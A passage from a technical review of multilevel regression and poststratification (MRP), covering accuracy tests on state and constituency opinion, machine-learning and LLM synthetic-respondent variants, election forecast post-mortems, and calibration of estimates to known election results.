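Before Buttice and Highton's study, researchers had tested MRP on only a handful of issues. Buttice and Highton took 89 policy questions, each with at least 25,000 American respondents, and drew 200 samples of 1,500 respondents for each question. They used the same predictors throughout, including two state-level ones, the Republican share of the presidential vote and the share of evangelicals and Mormons. In a sample of 1,500, about half the states are expected to have fewer than 20 respondents each.

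The correlation between the estimates and the true state figures averaged 0.09 for the worst question and 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. On nearly half the questions, the average error was more than three-quarters of the standard deviation between states. If state opinion follows a normal distribution, giving every state the national average would produce an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations, so for many questions MRP barely improved on the national average.

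MRP did well when the state predictors closely tracked opinion on the question, and when differences in opinion between states were large relative to differences within them. These two conditions explained most of the variation in its performance. How well respondents' own traits predicted their answers mattered little. Both conditions held for 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the rest. Earlier tests had relied heavily on such issues.

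The two conditions tend to occur together, so Buttice and Highton also simulated populations in which they could vary each one separately. They set each condition to a low or high value from the range found in the real questions.

| State predictors | Differences between states | Average correlation | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 80% |
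| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 79% |

The most accurate estimates had the least trustworthy ranges. Buttice and Highton calculated the ranges by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the respondents and measures how much the estimates change. This captures variance but misses the bias that arises when pooling pulls a state's estimate away from its true value. Even in the third row's simulation, where overall coverage was 91 per cent, only 48 per cent of the states had coverage between 85 and 95 per cent.

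An analyst with one sample cannot reliably tell whether the predictors are strong, since much of the apparent variation between states is sampling noise. Buttice and Highton therefore want researchers to give a theoretical reason for each predictor. A much larger survey also helps. The average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75 with 10,000 respondents, but hardly improved with 3,000. Direct estimates tended to do even worse than MRP on the questions where MRP did badly.

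Some of the measured error, however, came from the "true" state figures used to judge the estimates. Gelman (2013), in *Mister P*, published two replies to the study. In one, Lax and Phillips objected that these figures are themselves sample averages, and that the samples for small states are not large. In Buttice and Highton's own example, 95 Vermonters represent all of Vermont. Random error in the "true" figures lowers the correlation of even a perfect estimate, and Lax and Phillips put the real correlations about a third higher than the measured ones. That looks too high, because they put the average reliability of the "true" figures at about 0.8, and the textbook correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, would then add only 12 per cent. It would add much more for the questions whose "true" figures are noisiest.

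In the other reply, Yair Ghitza reran the experiment using MRP estimates from the full data as the truth and took the population frame from the census. The correlations were about 40 per cent higher than the published ones. Ghitza argues that using MRP estimates as the truth does not favour MRP, because the model gives each state its own effect. But the model still pools that effect heavily in the smallest states, so the estimate and the "truth" can share an error.

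The British figures need a similar correction. When 10,000 people are in the estimation sample, only about 75 per constituency remain for measuring true opinion. If opinion is fairly evenly split, sampling noise alone puts an average of 75 answers off by four to five points. Hanretty and colleagues' best estimates differed from those averages by about 5.5 points, so the estimates may have been off by only about three. Lax and Phillips tell users to expect a similar median error, about 2.7 points, when estimating opinion in American states from a small national sample. They also warn that with 1,000 respondents, the state estimates are spread only about 78 per cent as widely as actual state opinion.

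Lax and Phillips add that models of state opinion do not need interactions between demographic traits. Ghitza agrees for whole states but not for subgroups within them, and a value target usually describes something closer to a subgroup.

### Machine learning in place of the regression

A multilevel regression includes an interaction only if the analyst specifies it. If religion is associated with lower trust among old people but not among young ones, a model that only adds the effects of religion and age will be wrong about both groups. Many machine-learning methods find interactions automatically, so political scientists have tried them as the first step of MRP and kept poststratification as the second. One such method, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and also gives an uncertainty range. In 2019, Bisbee reported that BART reduced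 the average error by 20 to 30 per cent on Buttice and Highton's 89 questions.

In *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, Goplerud (2023) found that the code behind that result had mistakenly added random noise to the MRP estimates. After the correction, ordinary MRP did only slightly worse than BART, and Goplerud and Bisbee published a corrigendum together. Goplerud also tested "deep" MRP, a multilevel model that includes all two-way interactions between demographic traits and geography, as well as a three-way interaction among the demographic traits. Its performance was close to BART's. Including the right interactions thus seems to matter more than choosing between a multilevel model and a machine-learning method.

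Another approach, called stacking, combines several models. Each model predicts the answers of held-back respondents, and the analyst finds the weighted average of the predictions that best fits those answers. Goplerud took a stack from earlier work and replaced its ordinary MRP with deep MRP. The other models were the lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors), a random forest, gradient boosting and k-nearest neighbours. Deep MRP received the largest weight in samples of more than 1,500, and over 40 per cent of the total weight in samples of 5,000 or more.

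In samples larger than 1,500, deep MRP also predicted the held-back answers better than any other member of the stack, including k-nearest neighbours. Of the experiments that hid part of a survey, this comes closest to a direct comparison of regression and nearest-neighbour methods. It is limited evidence for steering, because it tested predictions of individuals' answers rather than the answer distributions of small groups, and the neighbour method did not use written profiles like those in ValuesRAG.

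A well-designed stack of models usually beats each of its members, but uncertainty ranges for its estimates are hard to calculate. Deep MRP does provide ranges, though Goplerud's fast approximation, which fits the model to 10,000 respondents in about 30 seconds, makes them too narrow unless the analyst adjusts them afterwards.

### A tournament on fourteen cells

MRP's reputation rests mainly on studies of American states and districts and of Europe, according to *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster Sampled Polls*. None of the experiments described so far estimates individual demographic cells with few or no respondents, which is the hardest case for a value target. Kim (2026) estimated such cells with Korean data in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*. Kim preregistered the methods, measures and predictions, though after a pilot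 with samples of 100.

The data come from the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey, which had 8,675 usable respondents. Sex and seven age bands divide them into 14 cells, the smallest with fewer than 250 people. Kim drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and ran ten estimators on every sample. The main results cover six yes-or-no questions about whether people use services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid content. Each estimate is for a single cell, so the comparison tests only partial pooling.

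Media use is not a value, and it differs greatly by age. Giving every cell the overall average is off by 11 to 13 points. Answers to many value questions probably differ less between age groups, so a model of age and sex would improve those estimates less.

The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the ten estimators.

| Estimator | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
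| Overall average for every cell | 13.00 | 12.21 | 11.73 | 11.44 | 11.30 |
| Direct estimate | 13.04 | 10.89 | 8.67 | 6.54 | 4.71 |
| Straight-line regression on age and sex | 10.62 | 9.21 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 10.21 | 7.52 | 5.53 | 4.19 | 3.30 |
| MRP | 8.76 | 6.48 | 4.93 | 3.79 | 3.02 |
| Previous year's full survey, unchanged | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

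Among the methods that used only the current sample, MRP had the lowest error at every sample size. With 100 respondents it was as accurate as direct estimation with about 384. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but at 800, when the average cell held 57 people, MRP's error was still 1.7 points lower. The plain regression, which lacks the multilevel structure, forces the effect of age into a straight line, so its error levels off at about 7 points however many people answer.

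Most of the gain over direct estimates came from pooling itself. With 50 respondents, pooling towards the overall average cut the error by 2.8 points, and MRP's use of age and sex cut it by another 1.5. But in Britain, pooling alone had contributed little.

The previous year's survey had a lower error than every other method at the two smallest sample sizes, but it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim drew equally small samples from it, they did worse than MRP at every size. Starting from the earlier survey and updating it with 800 current respondents gave an error of 2.47 points, the lowest in this part of the tournament. Surveys of values often have earlier waves that an analyst could use this way, although the waves tend to be further apart.

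Pooling also reduced the largest error among the 14 cells, from 78 points to 39 with 50 respondents and from 27 to 20 with 800. The cell with the largest error can change from draw to draw, so pooling could still make estimates worse for a particular group with unusual views.

### Cells with no respondents at all

Kim then hid each of the 14 cells in turn and had ten methods estimate it from the other 13. Four of the methods used outside information, and two of those four used synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer a survey as invented people. Kim had about 8,000 sets of answers from each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE. The table again shows average errors in percentage points. Its last row shows a combination that Kim devised after the tournament.

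| Estimator | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average (all that direct estimation can offer) | 13.70 | 12.96 | 12.48 | 12.23 | 12.09 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 14.21 | 13.33 | 12.87 | 12.67 | 12.62 |
| Synthetic answers as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.42 | 14.43 |
| Synthetic answers with a bias correction (EXAONE) | 9.52 | 8.88 | 8.40 | 8.05 | 7.88 |
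| MRP | 11.09 | 8.74 | 6.86 | 5.50 | 4.59 |
| MRP with synthetic answers as a predictor (Gemini) | 8.33 | 6.65 | 5.38 | 4.40 | 3.66 |

The third row hardly changes because of the way a fixed prior works. A prior is an estimate that the analyst holds before seeing the cell's own data and then updates. Kim took it from the synthetic answers for that cell:

estimate = (y + κ·p₀) / (n + κ).

Here y is the number of users among the cell's n respondents, p₀ is the share of users among the synthetic answers, and κ is the number of respondents the prior counts as. Suppose that p₀ is 70 per cent and κ is 10. If the survey reached four people in the cell and one is a user, the estimate is (1 + 7) / 14, or 57 per cent. If it reached nobody, the estimate is 7 / 10, the original 70 per cent, and any other κ would give the same result. The other 13 cells might show that the synthetic answers are consistently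 15 points too high, but the formula cannot apply that correction to the hidden cell. More data from other cells can change κ, and therefore the width of the range, but not the estimate. The error also stayed the same, at 3.67 points, for every sample size when Kim used the previous year's survey as a fixed prior.

MRP estimates the hidden cell by combining effects estimated from other cells. For the oldest women, it takes the effect of age from the oldest men and the effect of sex from the younger age bands. Both effects become more precise as the survey grows, which is why the error fell from 11.09 points to 4.59. Pooling towards the overall average also uses other cells, but only to estimate that average, so its estimate for a hidden cell doesn't depend on age.

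This was a fairly easy test because Kim hid only one cell at a time, which always left the other sex in the same age band in the data. A real survey may have no respondents in several adjacent cells, such as everyone over 75 in a rural region, and the age effect would then have to be estimated from younger respondents.

No estimator in the tournament copied nearest neighbours, so the results don't show how much MRP's adjustment for sex helps. Estimating the oldest women by averaging the oldest men and the next-oldest women would omit this adjustment, which MRP learns from the other age bands.

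### Synthetic answers as a predictor

Used directly as estimates, the synthetic answers were about 14 points off, worse than assigning every cell the overall average. Part of the error arose because the invented people were all 19 or older, while the youngest survey cell covered ages 10 to 19. The EXAONE answers for that cell were 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and 11.8 points from those of the whole cell.

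One remedy is to measure how far off the synthetic answers are in the cells that have respondents, fit a line through those errors by age, and subtract it from the synthetic answers in every cell. With 50 respondents, this bias correction brought the EXAONE error down to 9.52 points, against 11.09 for MRP. But Kim's registered rule required a method to win in about 97.5 per cent of draws, and this one won in 92.5 per cent. With 400 or more respondents, MRP was clearly ahead. Across 40 registered comparisons on hidden cells, the synthetic methods beat MRP or simple pooling in ten and lost in 22, with no clear winner in the other eight.

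The combination in the last row of the table uses the synthetic answers differently. It keeps MRP and adds one predictor:

log-odds of use = α₀ + α(sex) + α(age) + γ·(s − s̄).

Here s is the log-odds of the synthetic share for the cell, and s̄ is the average of s over all cells. The model estimates γ from the cells with respondents. If the synthetic answers exaggerate the differences between cells twofold, γ should be about a half, and if they are unrelated to the real differences, it should be near zero. Subtracting s̄ removes any error in s that is the same in every cell, so the predictor only needs to get the pattern across cells roughly right.

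With Gemini's answers, the combination's error was 2.75 points lower than MRP's at 50 respondents and 0.93 points lower at 800. With EXAONE's answers, the gains were less than a point and were no longer detectable with 200 or more respondents. To check whether any improvement to a basic model would have done as well, Kim also tested a stronger MRP with smoothly changing age effects and an interaction between age and sex. This reduced the error at 50 respondents to 9.86, but the Gemini combination was still 1.5 points better. These comparisons rest on a single survey and are exploratory, because Kim designed both models after seeing the main results.

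They do agree with the British finding that the most useful addition is a predictor measured for the target itself. A regression could include a nearest-neighbour average as a predictor in the same way. Fitting the regression to well-covered cells would then show how much weight to give that average, instead of assuming that the neighbours' answers match the target's.

### Ranges that get worse with more data

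With more respondents, MRP's estimates became more accurate, but its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure less often. Across all eight questions in the survey, this coverage fell from 85.8 per cent with 50 respondents to 81.9 per cent with 800. Kim had expected coverage to be worst in the smallest samples.

The likely reason is that more respondents narrow the range without reducing the bias, which also made the margins of error misleading in Pew's study. Kim's main MRP model adds an effect for sex to an effect for age and has no term for the individual cell. If young women use a service more than the two effects imply, the estimate for them stays too low however many people answer. With a bias of 3 points, a 95 per cent range contains the truth about 91 per cent of the time when the standard error is 5 points, but only about 68 per cent of the time when it is 2 points. Kim does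 not claim to have identified the cause. Another possible cause is that the model used unweighted answers while the true figures used survey weights. The weighted and unweighted true figures differ by 2 points on average.

Coverage was worst for cells where almost everyone or almost no one used a service. In the quarter of cases closest to 0 or 100 per cent, MRP's ranges contained the truth 68 per cent of the time with 100 respondents, compared with 92 to 96 per cent in the middle quarters. Value questions on which a group is nearly unanimous could have the same problem. Coverage also fell when ranges based on the 2024 survey were checked against the 2025 figures, to about 69 per cent with 50 respondents and 52 per cent with 800.

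None of the alternatives reached 95 per cent coverage either, though some came closer than MRP. With EXAONE's answers as a fixed prior, coverage was between 85 and 91 per cent. In the cells closest to 0 or 100 per cent, coverage was 82 per cent with pooling towards the overall average and 68 per cent with MRP. Combining MRP with synthetic answers gave coverage of between 80 and 89 per cent when no cells were hidden. With Gemini's answers as a fixed prior, coverage was only 53 to 56 per cent for hidden cells. Polls have also produced ranges that were too narrow when checked against election results. A developer who wants to attach a 95 per cent range to a value target could hide well-sampled cells of the values survey, count how often the ranges contain the hidden figures, and widen the ranges until about 95 in 100 do.

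## Election results as a check on the estimates

An election result can expose a bias that runs through an entire survey, which splitting the survey cannot do, because the vote count includes people who never answer surveys. Pollsters have a long record of using MRP in elections, but nearly all of it concerns estimates for places rather than demographic groups.

### From an Xbox poll to seat forecasts

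In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, polled more than two million people by post and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. In *Forecasting with nonrepresentative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) attribute the polling industry's adoption of representative samples largely to that failure. They wanted to know whether statistical adjustment could correct an equally unrepresentative sample. According to *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data*, a post by one of the researchers on the blog Messy Matters, they ran a daily opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. About 93 per cent of the respondents were men, and about two-thirds were under 30.

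The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by state, sex, race, age, education, party, ideology and vote in 2008, and applied MRP. The adjusted estimates were in line with the forecasts of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls. The choice of traits probably explains much of this agreement. The sample had far too few older women, but an older woman who was a Democrat and had voted for Barack Obama in 2008 was very likely to vote for him again, and the model could estimate that from other Democrats who had voted for Obama.

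YouGov regards the 2017 British general election as the landmark for its MRP model. The model correctly pointed to a parliament with no majority party, while most other forecasters expected the Conservatives to increase their majority. By the 2024 general election, several other companies had adopted the method.

### Polling error beyond sampling error

A poll's stated margin of error covers only random sampling error. For a poll of 1,000 people split evenly between two candidates, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95 per cent margin is about 3 points. State polls of American elections for president, senator and governor have had errors about twice as large as their stated margins imply. With errors of that size, a nominal 95 per cent range contains the result only about two-thirds of the time.

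Morris, whose MOSAIC system estimates opinion in American states and districts, mentions the same ratio as a rule of thumb for total survey error. The ratio affects how to interpret a difference between two estimates. MOSAIC's monthly figures for Donald Trump's approval rating typically differed from 230 independent state polls by 3.9 points. If the polls had only sampling error, MOSAIC's error would be about 3.5 points, but if the polls' total error was twice their sampling error, MOSAIC's would be about 1.9 points.

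Polls of the same election often err in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove the error. In the US midterms of November 2026, the final polling average gave the Democrats a lead of 8.9 points in the national House vote. They were on course to win by about 13, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026). *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the final lead nearer 14. Across all the races Morris examined, the Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. They did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

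Morris attributes most of the miss to the models pollsters use to guess who will vote. In Morris's September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote preferred the Democrats by 15.2 points, which was close to the result. In MRP, this is an error in the population frame, because the weights describe the wrong electorate even if the estimate for each cell is right. Rothschild raises a related possibility. Nearly 70 per cent of national polls in 2024 weighted their samples by party or past vote, and a pollster who makes a sample resemble the 2024 electorate will understate the Democrats if many Trump voters then stay at home.

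A value target does not depend on turnout, because it covers everyone in the group whether they vote or not. In this respect, election misses probably exaggerate the error to expect in a survey of values. The other main source of shared error, differences between respondents and non-respondents within a cell, affects both election polls and surveys of values. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), a forecast by a polling company, reports that among people who had voted for Trump in 2016, 90 per cent of those with no trust in the news media voted for him again in 2020, compared with 66 per cent of those with at least moderate trust. Republicans with little trust are also less likely to answer surveys. A sample with the right number of past Trump voters can therefore still contain too many who are about to stop voting for him.

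Focaldata simulated the election 50,000 times to allow for national and local polling errors. Its central forecast was 237 Democratic seats in the House, with a 90 per cent range of 225 to 251. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that, two days after the vote, the Democrats had won or were projected to win 255 to 260. This is not a clean test of MRP, because a 90 per cent range should miss one time in ten and the forecast also drew on public polls and other information. Still, forecasters can underestimate polling error even when they explicitly allow for it.

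### A British forecast that was 59 seats out

Chris Hanretty, one of the political scientists behind the British constituency experiment, also built the model that the polling firm Survation used for the 2024 general election. Hanretty's *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (2024), written the day after the vote, openly acknowledges that the model failed. It had put Labour's national share at 40.7 per cent, six points too high, and the Conservatives' at 22.5 per cent, about two points too low. The model also gave Labour almost no chance of winning fewer than 418 seats, but Labour won 411.

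The table shows the forecast, the result, and a second forecast that Hanretty made afterwards by correcting the national vote shares.

| Party | Forecast seats (95% range) | Seats won | Forecast with true national shares (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 470 (439–500) | 411 | 406 (366–448) |
| Conservative | 68 (40–100) | 121 | 112 (72–154) |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 (48–70) | 71 | 66 (55–79) |
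| SNP | 14 (7–23) | 10 | 15 (7–27) |
| Reform | 15 (5–27) | 4 | 17 (6–33) |
| Green | 4 (1–7) | 4 | 8 (3–14) |
| Plaid Cymru | 3 (1–5) | 4 | 4 (2–6) |
| Other | 0 (0–1) | 6 | 2 (1–5) |

The original ranges contained the result for only three of the eight rows. They reflected the uncertainty the model could estimate from its data, and nothing in the data indicated that Labour voters were over-represented.

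Hanretty tested whether the model had at least captured the differences between constituencies by comparing it with uniform national swing. This older method adds the change in a party's national share to its share in each constituency at the previous election. Hanretty gave both methods the same wrong national figures, so they differed only in how they spread support across the country. The typical error in a party's constituency share was 5.55 points for MRP and 7.61 for uniform swing. For the Conservatives, MRP nearly halved the error, from 8.15 points to 4.39. Uniform swing was more accurate for the SNP and Plaid Cymru, and marginally more accurate for the Greens.

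Most of MRP's advantage disappears when the two methods are compared only on seat totals. Summed over all parties, the errors were 153 seats for uniform swing and 146 for MRP. Labour won 411 seats, and uniform swing's estimate of 379 was closer than MRP's 470 because two errors offset each other. The estimate of Labour's national share was too high, and uniform swing converted that share into too few seats.

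For the corrected forecast, Hanretty weighted each respondent by their party's actual share divided by its forecast share. A Labour supporter counted as 0.85 of a person (34.7 / 40.7), and a Conservative as 1.08. Refitting the model with these weights put Labour on 406 seats and brought all of the eight rows except Reform and "other" inside their ranges.

The refit separates a bias that every constituency shares from errors in the local pattern. Correcting the shared bias reduced the error in Labour's total from 59 seats to five, but the typical error in a constituency share fell only from 5.55 points to 5.08, a reduction of about 16 per cent in mean squared error. The total improved much more because a shared bias shifts every close seat in the same direction, whereas local errors go in both directions and largely cancel when the seats are added up. The local pattern was therefore accurate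 enough for a national total, and much better than that of uniform swing, which had a typical error of 7.07 points with the true shares, but it was still quite inaccurate in many individual constituencies. A developer who wants a target for one group, like someone who wants the figure for one constituency, cannot count on errors cancelling.

Hanretty's largest errors show where pooling is weakest. The model's typical error across parties was 21 points in Blackburn and 16 in Dewsbury and Batley, and most of the ten constituencies with the largest errors had a strong independent candidate. Voters there had a reason for their choice that demographics and past results could not reveal. Pooling has a similar problem with a survey cell whose members hold views that differ from what their traits predict.

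Hanretty tested two other explanations for Labour's inflated share, and neither accounted for it. Changing how sure respondents had to be that they would vote made hardly any difference. Using only the most recent interviews left Labour's share about the same and made the Conservative figure worse. The most likely cause is therefore the kind of people who responded. Other pollsters also overstated Labour's share, and the British Polling Council's *The 2024 General Election* collects their explanations.

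The original forecast also overestimated parties where they were weak and underestimated them where they were strong. Pooling tends to produce this flattening, and some companies stretch their estimates to undo it. In Hanretty's refit, the flattening disappeared for the three largest parties, so the biased sample had caused part of what looked like excessive pooling. Hanretty suspects that stretching improved some companies' seat totals by offsetting one error with another.

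### MRP against simpler forecasts

Companies that use the same method can get very different results. *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*, an online leaderboard, compares 2024 forecasts on a common scale. Its figure for Survation is slightly lower than Hanretty's, presumably because the scoring differs.

| Forecast | Method | Constituencies right | Typical error in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
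| YouGov | MRP | 573 | 3.2 points |
| Election Maps | Projection from national polls | 569 | 4.1 points |
| Focaldata | MRP | 551 | 4.5 points |
| Survation | MRP | 531 | 4.8 points |
| Savanta | MRP | 497 | 5.8 points |

The best forecast and one of the two worst both used MRP. A website that projected ordinary polls onto constituencies did better than most of the MRP models. The gap between YouGov and Savanta is larger than the gap between MRP and uniform swing in Hanretty's test. The data and the details of the model evidently matter at least as much as the general method.

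YouGov's model again produced the best public seat forecast at the Australian election of May 2025, but its estimate was still too low. It gave Labor 84 seats when almost everyone else expected no party to win a majority. By the time of YouGov (2025)'s review, Labor had won 93 seats, with some still undecided, which was above the top of the model's range. The model had given Labor 53 per cent of the vote against its main rival, and the count was heading for 54.5 to 55. This small error, of up to two points in the same direction across the country, was enough to push the seat result outside the range.

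Accounts of the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026 differ because they compare MRP with different things. YouGov reports that its model picked the right winner in 63 of 73 constituencies and missed the parties' constituency shares by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for its nearest competitor. The model's largest seat errors were four too many for the SNP and five too few for the Conservatives, though both results fell within its ranges. YouGov also reports that most of the final MRP models got more than 60 constituencies right.

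In *MRPs*, Kelly compares the models with websites that apply swings to ordinary polls. By most measures, YouGov ranked second or third when placed among these websites, and every other MRP was no better than the least accurate website. Both accounts can be right, because predicting 60 of 73 winners correctly is less impressive if most of those seats were never in doubt. A simple swing projection will get the safe seats right too. In Strathkelvin and Bearsden, which was in doubt, three MRP models predicted three different winners.

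Some of the Scottish errors were plain mistakes. Two companies gave the Greens a share of the vote in constituencies where the party had no candidate. One of them also misapplied the formula for regional seats and gave the SNP 11 seats that its vote did not justify. Partial pooling did not cause these mistakes, but they show a practical drawback of MRP, which has more steps than a search for similar respondents and so gives analysts more chances to go wrong.

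In Wales, which voted on the same day under a new electoral system, YouGov predicted the exact number of seats for Plaid Cymru, Reform, the Greens and the Liberal Democrats. Its vote shares were off by an average of 1.3 points, in an election that reduced Labour to nine seats out of 96. Kelly agrees that MRP did better there and thinks it more likely that English pollsters failed to adapt their models to Scotland than that Scotland is too complex to model. A multilevel model can evidently stay accurate through large political change, as long as its predictors still describe how voters divide.

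### Small errors and ranges that are too narrow

The July 2026 test of MOSAIC covers many more areas than one company's seat forecast. Morris rebuilt the system's population frame as it would have stood before the November 2024 US elections, matched it to the 2020 presidential result, and compared the estimates with the official returns. The table shows errors in the Democratic share of the two-party vote or, for the Senate, its nearest equivalent.

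| Contest | Areas | Typical error | 95% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 50 states | 1.6 points | 54% |
| Senate | 33 states | 2.0 points | 61% |
| House | 393 districts | 3.4 points | 82% |

The model predicted the correct winner in every state, in all but one of the Senate races and in 386 of the 393 districts. A second test on the 2022 midterms gave typical errors of 3.8 points for the Senate and 3.9 for the House. Morris chose some features of the system after comparing versions on the 2024 results, so those errors are probably lower than they would be in a new election.

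The ranges were much worse than the estimates, as in Kim's tournament. Assuming normally distributed errors, they would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide for the presidential contest, 2.3 times for the Senate and 1.5 times for the House to reach 95 per cent coverage. Morris's explanation, which matches the warning from Pitts and colleagues about synthetic frames, is that the model treats the frame as exact, so the ranges omit errors in its imputed traits, survey-based party figures and adjustments to past results. The House ranges probably did better because district estimates are more uncertain to begin with, so the omitted frame error is a smaller part of the total. If so, ranges for small cells may be less misleading than ranges for whole populations, though even the House ranges fell well short of 95 per cent coverage.

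A shared bias again distorted a total more than the individual areas. The House estimates favoured the Democrats by 1.6 points too much on average. As a result, Morris's simulations gave the party an 83 per cent chance of a majority, even with an added allowance for error in the party figures. The Democrats won 215 seats, three short of a majority.

Much of MOSAIC's accuracy comes from data on how each cell voted last time and which party its members identify with, which a survey of values seldom has. Once the model included these traits, adding detailed geography changed the typical error for states by only about a hundredth of a point, because where people live is largely a proxy for how they vote. The party figures also corrected a bias that demographics could not. In the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, a Democratic lean of about 2.4 points remained after Morris had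 matched the sample to the population on every demographic and geographic trait. An election forecaster has an official count of how every area answered almost the same question four years earlier. An analyst who estimates trust in strangers from age, sex and education has no such count, and should expect larger errors than MOSAIC's.

### Correcting estimates to a known result

Once an area's result is known, an analyst can make the cell estimates agree with it. The usual tool is the logit shift, which adds the same number, δ, to the log-odds of every cell in the area. The analyst looks for the δ that satisfies

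Σ N_c · logit⁻¹(logit(p_c) + δ) / Σ N_c = known result,

where p_c is the estimate for cell c, N_c is the number of people in it, logit turns a share into log-odds, and logit⁻¹ turns it back.

Suppose an area has two cells of equal size, and the model estimates a party's support at 40 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. The estimate for the area is 55 per cent, but the party wins 60 per cent of the vote. Adding a δ of 0.225 to each cell's log-odds raises the estimates to 45.5 and 74.5 per cent, which average 60.

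The adjusted estimates now match the total exactly, but those for individual cells may still be wrong. If true support was 50 per cent in the first cell and 70 per cent in the second, the model's original estimate was ten points too low for the first and correct for the second. After the shift, the first is 4.5 points too low and the second 4.5 points too high. This happens because the shift assumes that the model is wrong by the same amount, on the log-odds scale, in every cell. That assumption is safest in small areas whose residents resemble one another.

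This correction applies only to the question on the ballot. An extension published in 2026 carries it over to related opinions that have no official result. The reasoning is that a survey's errors on related questions tend to go together. If it understates the Democratic vote in a county, it probably understates support for abortion rights there too. The analyst fits one multilevel model to all the questions at once and estimates how strongly their county effects are correlated, after allowing for the traits in the model. With one known result, the expected correction to another question is

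δ₂ = ρ · (σ₂ / σ₁) · δ₁.

Here δ₁ is the logit shift for the known result, ρ is the correlation between the county effects on the two questions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of those effects. If δ₁ is 0.225, ρ is 0.7, and σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, then δ₂ is about 0.16, which would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 54. If ρ is zero, the estimate does not change. Ordinary MRP in effect assumes that ρ is zero, because it does not use the error on one question to adjust the estimate for another.

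Political scientists tested the extension on Michigan's 2022 elections, using 2,504 respondents whom SurveyMonkey had recruited as they finished other questionnaires. The state voted for governor and secretary of state and on an abortion-rights referendum, which stood in for a policy opinion. Without correction, MRP's county estimates of the abortion vote were off by an average of 7.0 points. Calibrating to the result for governor cut this to 2.8 points, and adding the result for secretary of state cut it to 2.4. The second result helped little because it contained much the same information as the result for governor.

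Calibrating to the governor's result reduced the average bias in the secretary of state race from 4.5 points to 1.4, and the worst county error from about 25 points to nine. Researchers can use the method without knowing why the survey was wrong, because it corrects for unrepresentative respondents, a poor model and an inaccurate frame in the same way, as long as the error appears in both questions.

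The method's main assumption is that errors on two questions are correlated as strongly as the county effects the model finds among respondents. People who answer political surveys tend to hold more consistent sets of opinions than those who don't, which would make the correction too large. Michigan was also a favourable case, since the abortion vote divided people in much the same way as the vote for governor. Attitudes to premarital sex might follow the vote closely enough for the method to help, but trust in strangers may not, and the correction would then be small even if the error in the trust estimate was large.

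### Secret ballots and group estimates

Officials publish how each constituency voted, but there is no record of how groups within it, such as older women, voted. Election results can therefore check an MRP model's cell estimates only after poststratification has added them together, and errors in different cells can cancel out.

An election result for an area constrains estimates most for its largest group and least for the small groups for which survey data are scarcest. Suppose 80 per cent of a district's voters are white and 20 per cent are Hispanic, and the Republican wins 52 per cent. That result fits a model in which 60 per cent of white voters and 20 per cent of Hispanic voters chose the Republican, but it fits one with 55 and 40 per cent equally well. Support among white voters must lie between 40 and 65 per cent, while support among Hispanic voters could be anything from zero to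 100 per cent.

Figures for how groups voted come from surveys. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) puts the Hispanic vote at 62 per cent Democratic and 35 per cent Republican, based on a poll of about 79,500 voters of all groups. Such polls can disagree widely. For 2020, five sources put Trump's share of the Hispanic vote at 23, 28, 33, 36 and 38 per cent. An estimate of that share that missed one of these figures by ten points might match another exactly.

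The last of the five comes from *The Geography of Racially Polarized Voting* (Kuriwaki, Ansolabehere and colleagues, 2023), which used MRP to estimate how each racial group voted in all 435 congressional districts. The survey cells are sparse, like those that value targets require. The 2016 survey had 28,462 usable respondents, but the median district had 64, of whom three were Black and three were Hispanic.

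The survey provides a rough election test of a neighbour method because it selects respondents from an online panel to match each state's adult population, as sample matching does. Kuriwaki and colleagues put its typical error in statewide votes at 2 to 3 points after weighting, in the article's *Online Appendix*. Copying the answers of similar people can therefore work for a whole state with a large panel to draw on, but the statewide error doesn't show how well it would work for a cell with three respondents.

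Kuriwaki and colleagues calibrated their estimates to the official result in each district and to an outside survey's figures for how each racial group voted nationally. Their estimates for Hispanic voters show how little one can learn about a group from district results. Calibrating to the districts alone raised the estimated Trump vote among Hispanics by an average of 3.6 points, and adding the national figures then lowered it by 4.5 points. Both sets of estimates matched the official district results, so choosing between them required survey evidence.

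They also found that national differences between racial groups accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in voting across groups and districts in 2016, and geography for another 30 per cent. Election results test the geographical differences directly, but test the racial differences only through vote totals. The racial differences are the larger part and have more in common with a value target for a demographic group.

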